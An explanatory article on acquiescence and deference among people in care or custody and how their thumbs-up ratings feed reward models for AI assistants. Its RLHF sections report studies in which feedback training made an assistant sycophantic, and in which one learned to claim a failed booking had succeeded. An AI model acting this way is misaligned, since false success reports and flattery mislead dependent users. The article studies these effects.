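# Acquiescence and deference in feedback from people in care or custody

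## What are acquiescence and deference, and how does a rating train an assistant?

Acquiescence is answering yes or agreeing regardless of the question. Deference is giving the answer one believes a more powerful person wants. Either can distort anyone's ratings, but they are a particular concern with people who depend on others for care or are confined, including adults with intellectual disabilities, people with dementia, prisoners and detained patients. Services ask these people how satisfied they are, and researchers have long disagreed about how to interpret the replies. Companies that build AI assistants now ask their users a similar question and use the replies to change how the assistant behaves.

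In a hypothetical example, a man lives in a supported-living home, where staff help adults with disabilities run their own lives. He asks the assistant on the house tablet to book him a dentist's appointment. It books an optician's appointment instead and shows a cheerful confirmation with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons underneath, and he presses thumbs-up.

He may be satisfied because he liked the quick reply. He may have thought the buttons meant "carry on" and "stop", in which case he wasn't rating the reply. He may have pressed out of politeness, or because the support worker who set up the tablet is sitting beside him and he doesn't want to look difficult in front of someone who has a say in when he goes out. Or he may not know that anything went wrong, and won't find out until he is at the optician's on Thursday.

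In all five versions, the log shows one request, one answer and one positive rating. Each rating is a false approval, meaning a positive rating of something that failed or that the person did not want. In two of the versions, the satisfied one and the ignorant one, the man is entirely sincere. An honest rating can therefore be inaccurate, and a remedy for dishonesty may not fix inaccuracy, or vice versa.

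### Yes as a habit

*Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* (Robling, Ingledew and colleagues, 2010) defines acquiescence as agreeing with statements regardless of their content. *Questioning the answer*, an article on interviews with young people with intellectual disabilities, uses the blunter phrase "if in doubt, say yes". The usual way to detect acquiescence is to ask a reversed pair of questions, which have opposite meanings. If someone answers yes to both "Was the assistant helpful?" and "Was the assistant useless?", the two answers together cannot be a considered opinion.

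Nay-saying is the opposite pattern, in which he answers no to both. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, which describes a questionnaire for Brazilian school students, treats acquiescence and nay-saying as ends of a single dimension. On a scale from 1 to 5, some young people use 4 and 5 far more than 1 and 2 whatever the item is about, and others do the reverse.

Acquiescence and deference are response styles, or habitual ways of using an answer scale regardless of the question's content. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) contrasts response styles with response sets, which are temporary and depend on the situation, such as a job applicant's efforts to look good on a personality test.

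One account of why people agree with everything, which Nieto and colleagues take from earlier psychologists, has two steps. A person who understands a statement automatically accepts it for a moment, and only then reconsiders and perhaps rejects it. The second step takes effort, so someone who is tired, bored or out of their depth may never get to it. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, which means giving an acceptable answer without the thought the question was meant to prompt. Robling and colleagues list three things that make it more likely: low ability to retrieve and combine the relevant information, low motivation, and a hard question. Because the question's difficulty matters, a badly written form can produce acquiescence even in a clever respondent.

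Acquiescence can distort scores substantially, and it is hard to diagnose from the answers alone. Nieto and colleagues give an example with ten items, half of them worded in each direction, and two imaginary people whose true totals are 14 and 36. If each person answers half the items by agreeing regardless of what they say, the totals become 24 and 26, and two people at opposite ends of the scale look nearly identical. If they are careless instead and overlook that some items run the other way, both totals become 25. The careless person never took in the wording, while the acquiescent one read it and agreed anyway, but nobody could distinguish them from those totals.

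### Answers meant for a listener

The support worker beside the tablet can also affect the man's rating, for a different set of reasons. If he presses thumbs-up because he thinks she wants the tablet to be a success, that is deference, even if she hasn't asked him for anything or he is wrong about what she wants.

Social desirability is the broader tendency to present oneself in a way that people in general would approve of, as when the man claims to handle all his own appointments because a capable adult would. Robling and colleagues cite a distinction between two forms of it. *Impression management* is a conscious attempt to mislead, and it varies with whether answers are public or anonymous. *Self-deception* is unconscious and stays the same in both conditions. Privacy should therefore reduce only impression management. Robling and colleagues also cite a review of patient satisfaction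 in which surveys on the premises drew less critical answers than surveys elsewhere. Patients may have feared being overheard by the people who provide their care, but the finding does not prove this.

Compliance means going along with a request or a statement without privately accepting it. If a worker says "press the green one and we can go to lunch", a person in care may press it while still thinking the assistant is hopeless. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson described this as going along "for some instrumental gain" (quoted in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*). Pleasing someone and avoiding a row both count as gains.

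Suggestibility goes deeper, because the person comes to accept what the question or the questioner implies. For example, a worker says, "It got you the right one, didn't it?" and the person then believes that it did. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes Gudjonsson's test for this. The examiner reads out a story and asks twenty questions about it, then tells the person that they made a number of mistakes, however well they did, and asks all twenty again. One score, *yield*, measures how far the person accepted leading questions, and the other, *shift*, measures how far they changed their answers under pressure.

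Gudjonsson and Clark held that people give a suggestible answer only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner, and believe they ought to be able to answer. All three could easily be true of the man with the tablet. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*, which sets out their model, adds that such a person can still resist by replying "don't know", but a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down doesn't allow that reply.

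Deference, compliance and suggestibility are reactions to another person, whereas acquiescence and nay-saying are by definition habits that a person carries from one questioner to the next. Social desirability is partly a reaction and partly a habit. These definitions may not fit real people well. *Questioning the answer* reviews research that attributes much apparent acquiescence to how the interview is organised, and Kilsby, Bennert and Beyer (2002), in *Measuring and reducing acquiescence in vocational profiling procedures for first time job-seekers*, point to the interviewer's dominance and to the phrasing and order of the questions. (Their abstract, like many older papers, uses "mental retardation" for what researchers now call intellectual disability, which means marked limits in reasoning and everyday skills that begin early in life.) Estimates of how common acquiescence is vary widely,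 partly because the interview itself can affect the answers.

Perceived coercion and lowered expectations also affect feedback from people in care or custody. Perceived coercion is how far a person feels forced, which can differ from their legal status. A patient who signed himself in may still believe that a complaint will keep him there longer. Lowered expectations can make a person sincerely satisfied with poor treatment because nothing better seems possible. Somebody who has waited a month for every appointment may be sincerely delighted with the wrong one. He understands the question and nobody is pressing him, so asking him a reversed pair of questions would not reveal the problem.

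### From a press to a changed model

The standard method for training an assistant on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good people will find an answer. Third, they score new answers from the language model with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rater is anyone whose judgement enters this process, whether a paid annotator or a man with a tablet, and a training signal is any judgement or outcome that developers use to change the model.

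The simplest signal is a single approval, such as the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they oversampled hearts to make up a tenth of their million examples. Each example contained the recent conversation, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They then trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that a new reply will get a heart.

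This works as engineering, but the labels use 0 for both silence and dislike. Han and colleagues noticed that people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, so some of the 1s are closer to a goodbye than to a judgment. They do not claim that hearts measure true satisfaction. They chose them partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. That check is sensible for people who can leave, but a prisoner allowed only one assistant will return to it whatever he thinks of it.

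Reward models more often learn from a choice between two answers to the same request. Raters may get a finer scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a plain winner and loser before fitting the reward model. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

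Here *x* is the user's request, and *A* and *B* are the two answers. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that the rater prefers A to B, given that request. The rewards *r(x,A)* and *r(x,B)* are single numbers for how good each answer is as a reply to *x*. The constant *e* is about 2.718, and raising it to the power of a reward makes every term positive. The Greek letter σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88.

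Developers observe the choices but not the rewards, so they adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>) averaged over all the pairs. Each choice pulls on the difference between the two scores with a strength of 1 − σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>). If the reward model already scores one response 2 points above the other, a choice that agrees with that ranking has a pull of about 0.12, while a choice that contradicts it has a pull of 0.88. A false judgement therefore pulls hardest when the reward model had ranked the two responses correctly.

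The subtraction cancels any goodwill that a rater adds equally to every answer, which cannot happen with a single thumbs-up. Other distortions remain. A rater who wants to finish quickly may take the first acceptable option on a screen, or the last one in a list read aloud, patterns that Robling and colleagues attribute to satisficing. Deference also doesn't cancel if the worker beside the man prefers one of the answers.

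The formula has no term for who is choosing or who is watching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions, and notes that real data often violate them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that RLHF assumes the rater has a preference and the task captures it. They distinguish genuine preferences from *non-attitudes* (answers people with no view give because somebody asked), preferences constructed on the spot, and artefacts of the measurement. They concede that many comparisons with a clear quality difference are probably sound. They worry about contested or value-laden judgements, and they are writing about annotation in general. A person who fears the consequences of an answer poses a different problem, because he may have a firm preference and hide it.

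The third source of training signals is the user's next message, with no button to press. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who demands a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that he had asked for only yes or no. The method compares how probable each piece of the original answer is with and without the complaint as context, and discourages the pieces that the complaint makes less probable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise uses the content of negative messages to generate better answers. Neither method gets a correction from someone who has learnt not to complain.

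Positive messages are easier to misread. The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) adjusts a stored profile of each user, counting words such as "thanks" as a reward of up to +1 and words such as "redo" as −1. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small model to interpret users' reactions. Its first version took "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise for a failed attempt. Interpreting messages more accurately can fix that mistake, but it doesn't help when a user who cannot see that the task failed says thanks.

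Whatever the signal, the assistant is then updated on it and used again. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop with simulated users, repeatedly collecting conversations with the latest model and the users' thumbs up or down, training on them, and putting the new model in front of users. An assistant that goes through this loop repeatedly after its release is a continually learning assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues that such a loop would bring major gains, though its own experiments used a fixed set of conversations. In the supported-living home, the man's press would count in favour of the confident confirmation that went with the wrong booking. One press barely matters, but presses from a whole group of residents with the same reasons to press would matter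 more, and those residents would next be rating an assistant that their earlier ratings had helped to shape.

### Deference and sycophancy

A user who defers to the assistant can be confused with an assistant that flatters the user, because both conversations end in agreement. Lambert defines *sycophancy* as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the expense of truth. If the man insists that the dentist is open on Sunday and the assistant agrees despite the evidence of its own search, the assistant is sycophantic. If the assistant says that the dentist is open on Sunday and he agrees, although he has found the door locked on a Sunday, he is deferring to the assistant as he would to a powerful person. A tester can tell the two apart by changing one party's claim and checking whether the other's changes to match.

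Training on user approval can make an assistant sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The update's training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal probably amplified the shift, alongside other changes, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

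Deferential users pose a different problem. To flatter a user, an assistant needs an opinion to echo, but a deferential user may never voice one, and he approves whatever the assistant happened to do. Williams and colleagues simulated something close to the man's case, with users who asked for a booking and could not see that it had failed, and the model learned to report success. They give four reasons why users' feedback goes wrong: a taste for validation, short-sightedness, not seeing or understanding what the assistant did, and deliberate sabotage. The second and third could easily apply to a man waiting for Thursday, but none of the four covers the presence of a support worker beside him.

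## How often do people with intellectual disabilities say yes regardless of the question?

Some people would press thumbs-up even with no support worker in the room, because they say yes to most things. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how common this is among people with intellectual disabilities, and their figures vary widely. In one large study, between 11% and 36% of people answered acquiescently, depending on the question. In a smaller one, 85% contradicted themselves at least once. These two results disagree much less than they seem to, because of how researchers detect acquiescence and what else their methods pick up.

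### Detecting a false yes

A yes alone doesn't show acquiescence, because it may be true. To detect acquiescence, a researcher has to ask questions that a thoughtful person wouldn't answer yes to, or wouldn't answer yes to every time.

A reversed pair tests for acquiescence by asking, say, "Are you usually happy?" and some minutes later "Are you usually sad?" But people can contradict themselves without acquiescing. Some are careless. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, which is about questionnaires in general, gives examples of people missing the "un" in "unhealthy", or assuming that the new question is the same as the old one and repeating their answer. Negative wording is especially risky here because people with cognitive limitations find it harder to understand, according to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*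 (2023). And some pairs aren't opposites. A man who likes his home but would rather live near his sister can truthfully say yes to both "Do you like living here?" and "Would you like to live somewhere else?"

Another approach is to ask a question whose answer the researcher already knows to be no, such as "Did you come here by helicopter?" Mixed feelings can't explain a yes to that. But the person may not know the word, or may take the question as a joke and play along. He may also assume that the interviewer has a reason for asking, which is closer to suggestibility than to acquiescence. Someone who says no to everything gets a perfect score, so the researcher also needs some questions with a known yes. Absurd questions may also be too easy to detect acquiescence that appears only on harder ones. A person who says no to the helicopter question might still acquiesce when asked "Do staff respect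 your privacy?" because he finds it much harder to think about.

An interviewer can also ask the same question in two formats, first "Are you happy with your room?" and later "Are you happy or unhappy with your room?" A habit of saying yes affects only the yes/no version. If 80% of people say yes to that version but only 55% answer "happy" to the other, the difference looks like acquiescence.

When more people say yes to a yes/no question than choose the matching answer to an either/or question, the gap may have a cause other than acquiescence, because some people repeat whichever option they heard last. Rubin (1995), in *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, found this "echolalia effect" in half of his sample of 115 adults when they answered either/or and multiple-choice questions. Suppose that 60 out of 100 residents are happy with their rooms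 and nobody acquiesces, but 20 residents, including 12 of the happy ones, always repeat the last option. All 60 happy residents say yes to the yes/no question, but only 48 say "happy" when "unhappy" comes last. A researcher who attributes this 12-point gap to acquiescence would be wrong. Swapping the order would give 68, and the average of the two orders is 58, which is close to the true figure.

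The remaining method is to compare the person's answers with those of an informant, usually a relative or a paid carer. If a man says he cooks his own meals and his carer says he never has, the carer may be wrong, because she may not know what he does at weekends. If he is wrong, he may be bragging, which is social desirability rather than acquiescence. When the question is about his feelings, she can only guess. Even if their answers agree, that is weak evidence that he isn't acquiescing when most of the true answers are yes. If the carer says yes to 80% of the questions, a man who says yes to all of them will match her 80% of the time.

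### What a double yes is worth

People who guess are the biggest problem for the reversed pair. Someone who is equally likely to guess yes or no on each question will answer yes to both a quarter of the time, no to both a quarter of the time, and one yes and one no half the time. So a researcher who counts every double yes as acquiescence will also count many guessers.

Guessers produce as many double noes as double yeses, though, and that offers a way out. Imagine 100 residents who answer "Are you usually happy?" and "Are you usually sad?" in four different ways:

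| How they answer | People | Yes to both | No to both | One yes, one no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always no | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| At random | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After thinking about it | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 14 | 56 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row. Thirty people said yes to both, but only 20 of them are acquiescent. Subtracting the 14 double noes from the 30 double yeses gives 16, and the guessers drop out of that figure entirely. In symbols, if *a* people always say yes, *n* always say no and *g* guess, then

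$$\text{double yes} - \text{double no} = \left(a + \frac{g}{4}\right) - \left(n + \frac{g}{4}\right) = a - n$$

The excess is therefore the number of yes-sayers minus the number of nay-sayers, so it understates acquiescence whenever there are any nay-sayers. In this example, there are between 16 and 30 yes-sayers and between 0 and 14 nay-sayers. There could be as many as 56 guessers, since each double no could represent four guessers.

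Real people are rarely so extreme, and many probably just lean towards yes when they aren't sure. Subtracting the rate of double noes from the rate of double yeses also measures this lean. If a person answers each question independently and says yes with probability *p*, the chance of a double yes is *p*² and the chance of a double no is (1 − *p*)², so the difference is 2*p* − 1. Someone who says yes 70% of the time gives a double yes 49% of the time and a double no 9% of the time, a difference of 40 percentage points. The other 42% of the time, they give one yes and one no and pass the test.

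Even after the subtraction, the excess will be too high if people can truthfully answer yes to both questions in a pair, or if careless answers happen to favour yes. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* also points out that detecting a contradiction doesn't resolve it. If a respondent agrees both that he is tired and that he is fit, the researcher still doesn't know whether he is tired.

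### From Sigelman to Matikka and Vesala

Much of the later work responds to interviews that Carol Sigelman and colleagues published between 1980 and 1982. They talked for 20 to 30 minutes with children in institutions, adults in institutions, and children living in the community, and recorded how many questions of each type a person answered appropriately. Yes/no questions and choices among pictures were easiest, either/or questions were harder, and spoken multiple choice and open questions were harder still. People with higher IQs answered more of the questions, and the three groups did about equally well.

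Yes/no questions were useful because people answered them, but people could also acquiesce to them. Sigelman and colleagues found that acquiescence was common, especially among people with lower IQs, and titled one of their papers "When in doubt say yes". *Questioning the answer* reports that the view that people with intellectual disabilities are acquiescent by disposition has become widely held since the 1980s, although it has critics.

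In 1995 Heal and Sigelman reviewed studies that had asked people the same things in different formats. They concluded that the format biases the answers, because people tend to acquiesce to yes/no questions and to pick the last option in either/or questions. Rubin, whose doctoral committee Heal chaired, tested this in an experiment for his dissertation that year. He used the same formats to ask about three topics that people generally like (their home, friends they named, and friends in general) and three that they don't (prison, a specific physical pain, and pain in general). Hardly anyone is satisfied with pain, so a person who says they are probably hasn't considered the question. Whether people said they were satisfied depended on the wording as well as the topic.

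In Rubin's results, only 15% of the 115 adults answered three reversed pairs of yes/no questions without contradicting themselves. That is barely better than the 12.5% expected if they had all answered by tossing coins, which would give each person a one-in-two chance of passing each pair and a one-in-eight chance of passing all three.

They may not have been guessing, since a group in which 85% of people always said yes and 15% thought carefully would produce the same figure, as would many other mixtures. The 85% who slipped include acquiescent people, nay-sayers and guessers, so the figure isn't a rate of acquiescence or of nay-saying, though it does mean that at most 85% of the sample were nay-sayers. Nay-saying probably also varies with the topic. A resident who says yes to nearly everything might say no if an interviewer asks whether he has ever hit anyone.

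In a much larger study, Matikka and Vesala (1997) interviewed 616 people with intellectual disabilities using four reversed pairs. The share who acquiesced on a given pair ranged from 11.1% to 36.3%, and acquiescence did not correlate significantly with level of disability. These results are the best reason to doubt that acquiescence is a general feature of intellectual disability.

Even these percentages include some guessing. If everyone had guessed, 25% would have said yes to both questions in a pair. Guessing by fewer than half of the people could therefore account for a rate of 11.1%, with no acquiescence. The highest rate, 36.3%, is too high for guessing alone. Even if everyone who wasn't acquiescing had guessed, about 15% of the sample would have to be steady yes-sayers, or a larger number would have to lean mildly towards yes. If the two questions really were opposites, steady yes-sayers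 could have made up anything from about 15% to 36% of the sample on that pair, and probably more than 15%, because presumably some people thought about the question.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Rubin's 85% and Matikka and Vesala's 11% to 36% measure different things. Rubin counted people who contradicted themselves, in either direction, on at least one of three pairs of questions. Matikka and Vesala reported acquiescence separately for each pair. The more pairs a person answers, the more likely they are to contradict themselves at least once.

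Some arithmetic makes the two studies' figures comparable. If Rubin's respondents who contradicted themselves each did so on exactly one pair, the average rate per pair was only 28%. If they did so on all three, it was 85%. In Matikka and Vesala's sample, between 55% and 77% would have acquiesced at least once if acquiescing on one pair made a person neither more nor less likely to acquiesce on the others. If the same people acquiesced every time, the figure could be as low as 36%. The two studies' results could therefore be fairly close, even though comparing 85% with 11% suggests that one of them is badly wrong.

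The questions also affect how often people say yes. The rate Matikka and Vesala found varied more than threefold between question pairs, although the people were the same, so a fixed habit of saying yes cannot fully explain it. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research in which more demanding questions drew more biased answers, and says that questions about frequency, time or abstract ideas can be difficult. "How included do you feel in your community?" is an example of an abstract question.

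The studies also reached different people. *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* covers 11,391 adults who used disability services in the United States in 2008 and 2009. Nobody else could answer the selected questions for them. Interviewers judged that 62.1% of these adults answered with understanding and responded consistently, while more than 4,300 didn't meet that standard. A researcher who interviews only people like the 62% will probably find less acquiescence than one who tries to interview everybody. But the standard doesn't test for acquiescence, because a person who says yes to everything seems consistent unless the interviewer also asks a question with the opposite meaning.

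Leaving people out could also hide a link between acquiescence and level of disability. If the most disabled people are never interviewed, the remaining sample varies less, and any correlation shrinks. Guessing could hide the link too. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* reviews studies which found that, in the wider population, people with lower cognitive ability give more acquiescent, random and "don't know" answers. Someone who always says yes will say yes to both questions in every reversed pair, while someone who guesses will do so only a quarter of the time. If some people say yes when a question is hard for them and others guess when it is harder still, double yeses could rise and then fall as disability increases, leaving a simple correlation near zero. No one has shown that this happened in Matikka and Vesala's study, but their result doesn't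 rule it out.

Ramirez's 2005 study is the other main challenge to Sigelman's findings. She gave a yes/no fear survey to 75 children with intellectual disabilities and 240 without, and used ten of its items to measure acquiescence. The two groups did not differ significantly in acquiescence. Among the children with intellectual disabilities, acquiescence was not significantly correlated with IQ (−0.16).

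This evidence is weaker than it may look. With only 75 children, a correlation of −0.16 is compatible with anything from about −0.37, a moderate tendency for children with lower IQs to acquiesce more, to about +0.07, practically no relationship. The comparison group included children as young as 6, while the children with intellectual disabilities were all between 10 and 13. If younger children say yes more readily, the age difference could have hidden a difference due to disability. Still, Ramirez followed published recommendations for designing such items, and a large effect should have shown up. Her study is a good reason not to assume that children with intellectual disabilities acquiesce far more than others, at least when asked about their fears.

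These figures are old, and no acquiescence rate from the 2020s seems to have replaced them. One reason may be that researchers don't often ask people with intellectual disabilities directly. In *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, Kumar, Sawhney and colleagues (2024) searched for validated measures of how these patients fare in psychiatric care and found 35 papers that met their criteria. Clinicians fill in most of the measures, and few are suitable for patients or their families. One exception is a needs questionnaire with a five-point scale and symbols to help people choose. Kumar and colleagues add that researchers have left out people who don't speak or who express themselves in other ways, so no one knows how often those people would acquiesce.

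### One person's yes

An interviewer cannot reliably label one of the 100 imaginary residents from his two answers alone. If the resident says yes to both questions, the chance that he is a habitual yes-sayer is 20 in 30, or two-thirds. If he gives one yes and one no, the chance that he thought about the questions is 36 in 56, or 64%. Otherwise, he guessed and got lucky.

Asking more pairs of questions helps a great deal. Only about 5 of the 40 guessers would answer three pairs without a contradiction, so 88% of the residents who did so would have thought about their answers. A resident who said yes to all six questions would have a 97% chance of being a habitual yes-sayer. These percentages depend on the invented mixture in the table, and six questions on similar subjects may tire or annoy someone who struggles with interviews. But they do show that a run of contradictions is strong evidence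 about a person, unlike a single one.

Even a confirmed yes-sayer may be telling the truth. A man who says that he is usually happy and also that he is usually sad may be happy. An interviewer can't tell which from these two answers, but it would be a mistake to read his yes as a no. He also won't necessarily acquiesce about other things, since the rate varied so much between Matikka and Vesala's pairs. His IQ is little help in predicting whether he will. Taken at face value, Ramirez's correlation of −0.16 would mean that IQ accounts for less than 3% of the variation in acquiescence between children.

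Acquiescence is easier to measure in a group than in one person. A service that puts a reversed pair of questions to hundreds of residents can estimate how far their answers lean towards yes overall, without knowing which residents are responsible. It should do this before comparing homes, because a home where more people tend to say yes will seem to have more satisfied residents. The assistant on the house tablet asks for one rating per reply and never asks the opposite question, so its log can't be used even for this check.

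## Is the agreement a trait of the person or a product of the interview?

Counting double yeses doesn't explain why people give them. Some researchers think that people with intellectual disabilities have learnt to submit to whoever is asking. Others blame questions that are too hard, and a third group blames interviewers, who may press people until they agree. The cause matters because, if interviewers are the problem, a service could spend a year rewriting its questionnaire in plainer English and still get the same false answers.

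### A disposition to submit

When other people decide what a person wears, eats and does all day, agreeing with them may become a habit. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, an article based on conversations with 29 adults in the north of England, cites this as one supposed cause of acquiescence. One of the 29, a woman in a staffed home, said that residents couldn't go into the kitchen. When the interviewer asked whether she would like to, she gave a loud no and explained, "You mustn't get told off by the staff." She may not want to go in, but the reason she gave was about the staff. If she was deferring to them, she did it by saying no, so a researcher who counts only yeses would miss it.

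In 1993, Gudjonsson and his fellow psychologist Isabel Clare tried to measure such vulnerabilities by comparing people with mild intellectual disabilities to people of average ability. According to Shiels (1999), in *Interrogative Suggestibility of People With a Learning Disability* ("learning disability" is the British term for intellectual disability), the people with disabilities were more suggestible and acquiescent. They also confabulated more, meaning they filled gaps in their memory with imagined details.

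The suggestibility result supports the disposition theory less than it seems to. In Gudjonsson's test, 15 of the 20 questions about the story are leading. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?", which doesn't offer "neither" as an answer. Clare and Gudjonsson's two groups differed in how much they accepted such questions (yield), but not in how much they changed their answers after criticism (shift).

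The people with disabilities accepted more suggestions than the others before anyone criticised them, and a poor memory could explain that. They gave way no more than the others when an authority told them they were wrong, which is when someone with a general disposition to submit should give way most. Shiels describes a woman with a learning disability, studied by Gudjonsson and Gunn in 1982, who was suggestible only about facts she was unsure of. *A United States Forensic Sample for the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales*, which covers 334 people in legal cases that raised questions about confessions, likewise links yield (accepting suggestions before criticism) more to intellectual and cognitive variables, and shift (changing answers after criticism) more to emotional and personality ones.

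However, a person can get a low shift score by acquiescing consistently. A man who says yes to all 20 questions, hears that he has made mistakes, and says yes to all 20 again has a shift of zero, the same score as someone who fully resisted the pressure. A group with many people like him could therefore have an ordinary average shift even if its other members gave in as soon as they were criticized.

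Compliance is closer to what people usually mean by submission, because the person goes along without being persuaded. Gudjonsson and Joyce (2011), in *Interviewing adults with intellectual disabilities*, list it separately from suggestibility and acquiescence among the vulnerabilities that matter in police interviews. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* describes Gudjonsson's compliance scale as 20 statements that people mark true or false. Wherever "true" is the compliant answer, a person who habitually says yes will score as compliant even if he doesn't do what he is told.

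A desire to look good is another possible source of false answers. Langdon, Clare and Murphy (2010), in *Measuring social desirability amongst men with intellectual disabilities*, gave two questionnaires to 32 men with mild intellectual disabilities and 28 men without. On one, a man scored points for flatly denying common failings ("Do you ever get angry?"). On the other, he scored almost all his points for strongly claiming virtues ("Are you honest?"). The men with disabilities scored higher on both. Acquiescence can't explain this by itself, because a man who agreed with everything would have scored high on the virtues and low on the denials. A wish to look good would explain it, but so would a habit of choosing extreme answers, since only those earned points.

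When Langdon and colleagues adjusted for IQ, the difference in denials disappeared and the difference in claimed virtues partly did. But no adjustment can separate the effect of low IQ from that of life in services in this sample. The average IQs were 59 and 102, with little spread in either group, so practically every man with a low IQ also had a disability and used services. They also cite a study of Icelandic prisoners in which scores on the original versions of these questionnaires were not significantly related to suggestibility or compliance. If that holds more widely, wanting to look good and giving way to a questioner are separate tendencies, and there may be no single disposition to submit.

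### Questions that are too hard

In 2002 the psychologists Mick Finlay and Evanthia Lyons argued that people may also say yes because they don't know the answer, or because the question is too long or complex. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* discusses their work and explains that saying yes can hide a failure to understand. Finlay and Lyons's 2001 review, *Methodological issues in interviewing and using self-report questionnaires*, covers several sources of difficulty, including questions that require a quantity ("How many times did you go out last month?"), questions that require a generalisation ("Are people kind to you?"), and questions that contain a modifier, a word or clause that changes the sense of the whole question.

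In one of the article's pilot interviews, a man said that support staff chose his clothes every morning. When the interviewer asked whether he was happy with that, he said he was quite happy. When she asked whether he would rather pick his own, he said he would. Agreeing with both suggestions looks like acquiescence, but he may have missed the words "with that" and heard only a question about whether he was happy. He may also have understood both questions and meant both answers.

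The difficulty of the questions could also help explain why acquiescence varied so much between Matikka and Vesala's question pairs, but not why people say yes in particular. Someone confused by a question could also say no, guess, or say nothing. When the interviewer piloted the question "What do others like about you?", nobody answered it. If hard questions only made people guess, they would produce as many double noes as double yeses.

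Something else must make yes the more likely answer. It may be the mental shortcut described earlier, in which a person accepts a statement automatically and does not go on to reject it, or it may be embarrassment at not having understood, which depends partly on who is listening. A simpler question is the obvious remedy for the shortcut. If the cause is embarrassment, a more patient listener might work just as well.

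### Interviews run as tests

Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, attributed much of the acquiescence to the interview. They studied quality-of-life interviews using conversation analysis, which examines recorded talk turn by turn to see how each remark responds to the one before. They concluded that the interviews work as tests, in which interviewers keep rewording questions until they get a plausible and acceptable answer. People then appear to acquiesce, but probably not from any single motive.

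Rapley later published an exchange with a woman called Anne, which *Questioning the answer* retells. The interviewer has to record one of three answers: never, sometimes or usually. Anne answers a question with a plain no. That would be enough in ordinary conversation, but "no" isn't on the form, so the interviewer asks, "never?" Anne sticks to her answer, and does so again when the interviewer asks, "sometimes?" When the interviewer adds "or usually", she gives up her no and picks an answer in the form's terms.

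Anne changed her answer after learning from the interview that it wouldn't do, though she had learnt nothing new about the subject. Rapley calls this *pseudo-acquiescence*, but a scorer could easily record it as inconsistency or acquiescence. Shiels cites research in which children took a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and warns against assuming that adults with learning disabilities are like children. Still, most adults would probably draw the same conclusion if someone ignored their answer and asked again.

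*Questioning the answer* doesn't say whether Anne changed her answer out of submission or good sense, and the transcript doesn't show which it was. She did hold out twice, which an automatic wish to please doesn't easily explain. Rapley and Antaki found similar resistance in their own interviews and call it *anti-acquiescence*.

The same thing can happen without a form. The interviewer in *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* showed a man a picture story and asked what its main character, Frank, should do. He said he didn't know, and confirmed it when she checked. She then asked whether Frank could go and listen to another man's music, and he said yes. Asked whether Frank should not go, he said "Not go." The last two answers look like a failed reversed pair, but the man had already answered honestly twice and then went along with whatever came next. The article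 suggests that the interviewer should perhaps have stopped pressing him. The case could also fit Finlay and Lyons's explanation, because the question was too hard for him. Asking an easier question or recording "don't know" might have prevented the contradiction.

Pressing can also make a service look better than it is. *Shaping clients' answers* (Antaki, Young and Finlay, 2002) examines five taped interviews in which care staff with no formal training in interviewing took clients through a 42-item questionnaire about the service. The staff departed from neutrality in several ways that earlier research had found among trained professionals, and in some new ways. Antaki and colleagues argue that the net effect was to prompt more favourable answers. They have some sympathy for the interviewers, who could either read the questions word for word and sound robotic or adapt them to each client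 and lose the standard wording.

### How much can the interviewer explain?
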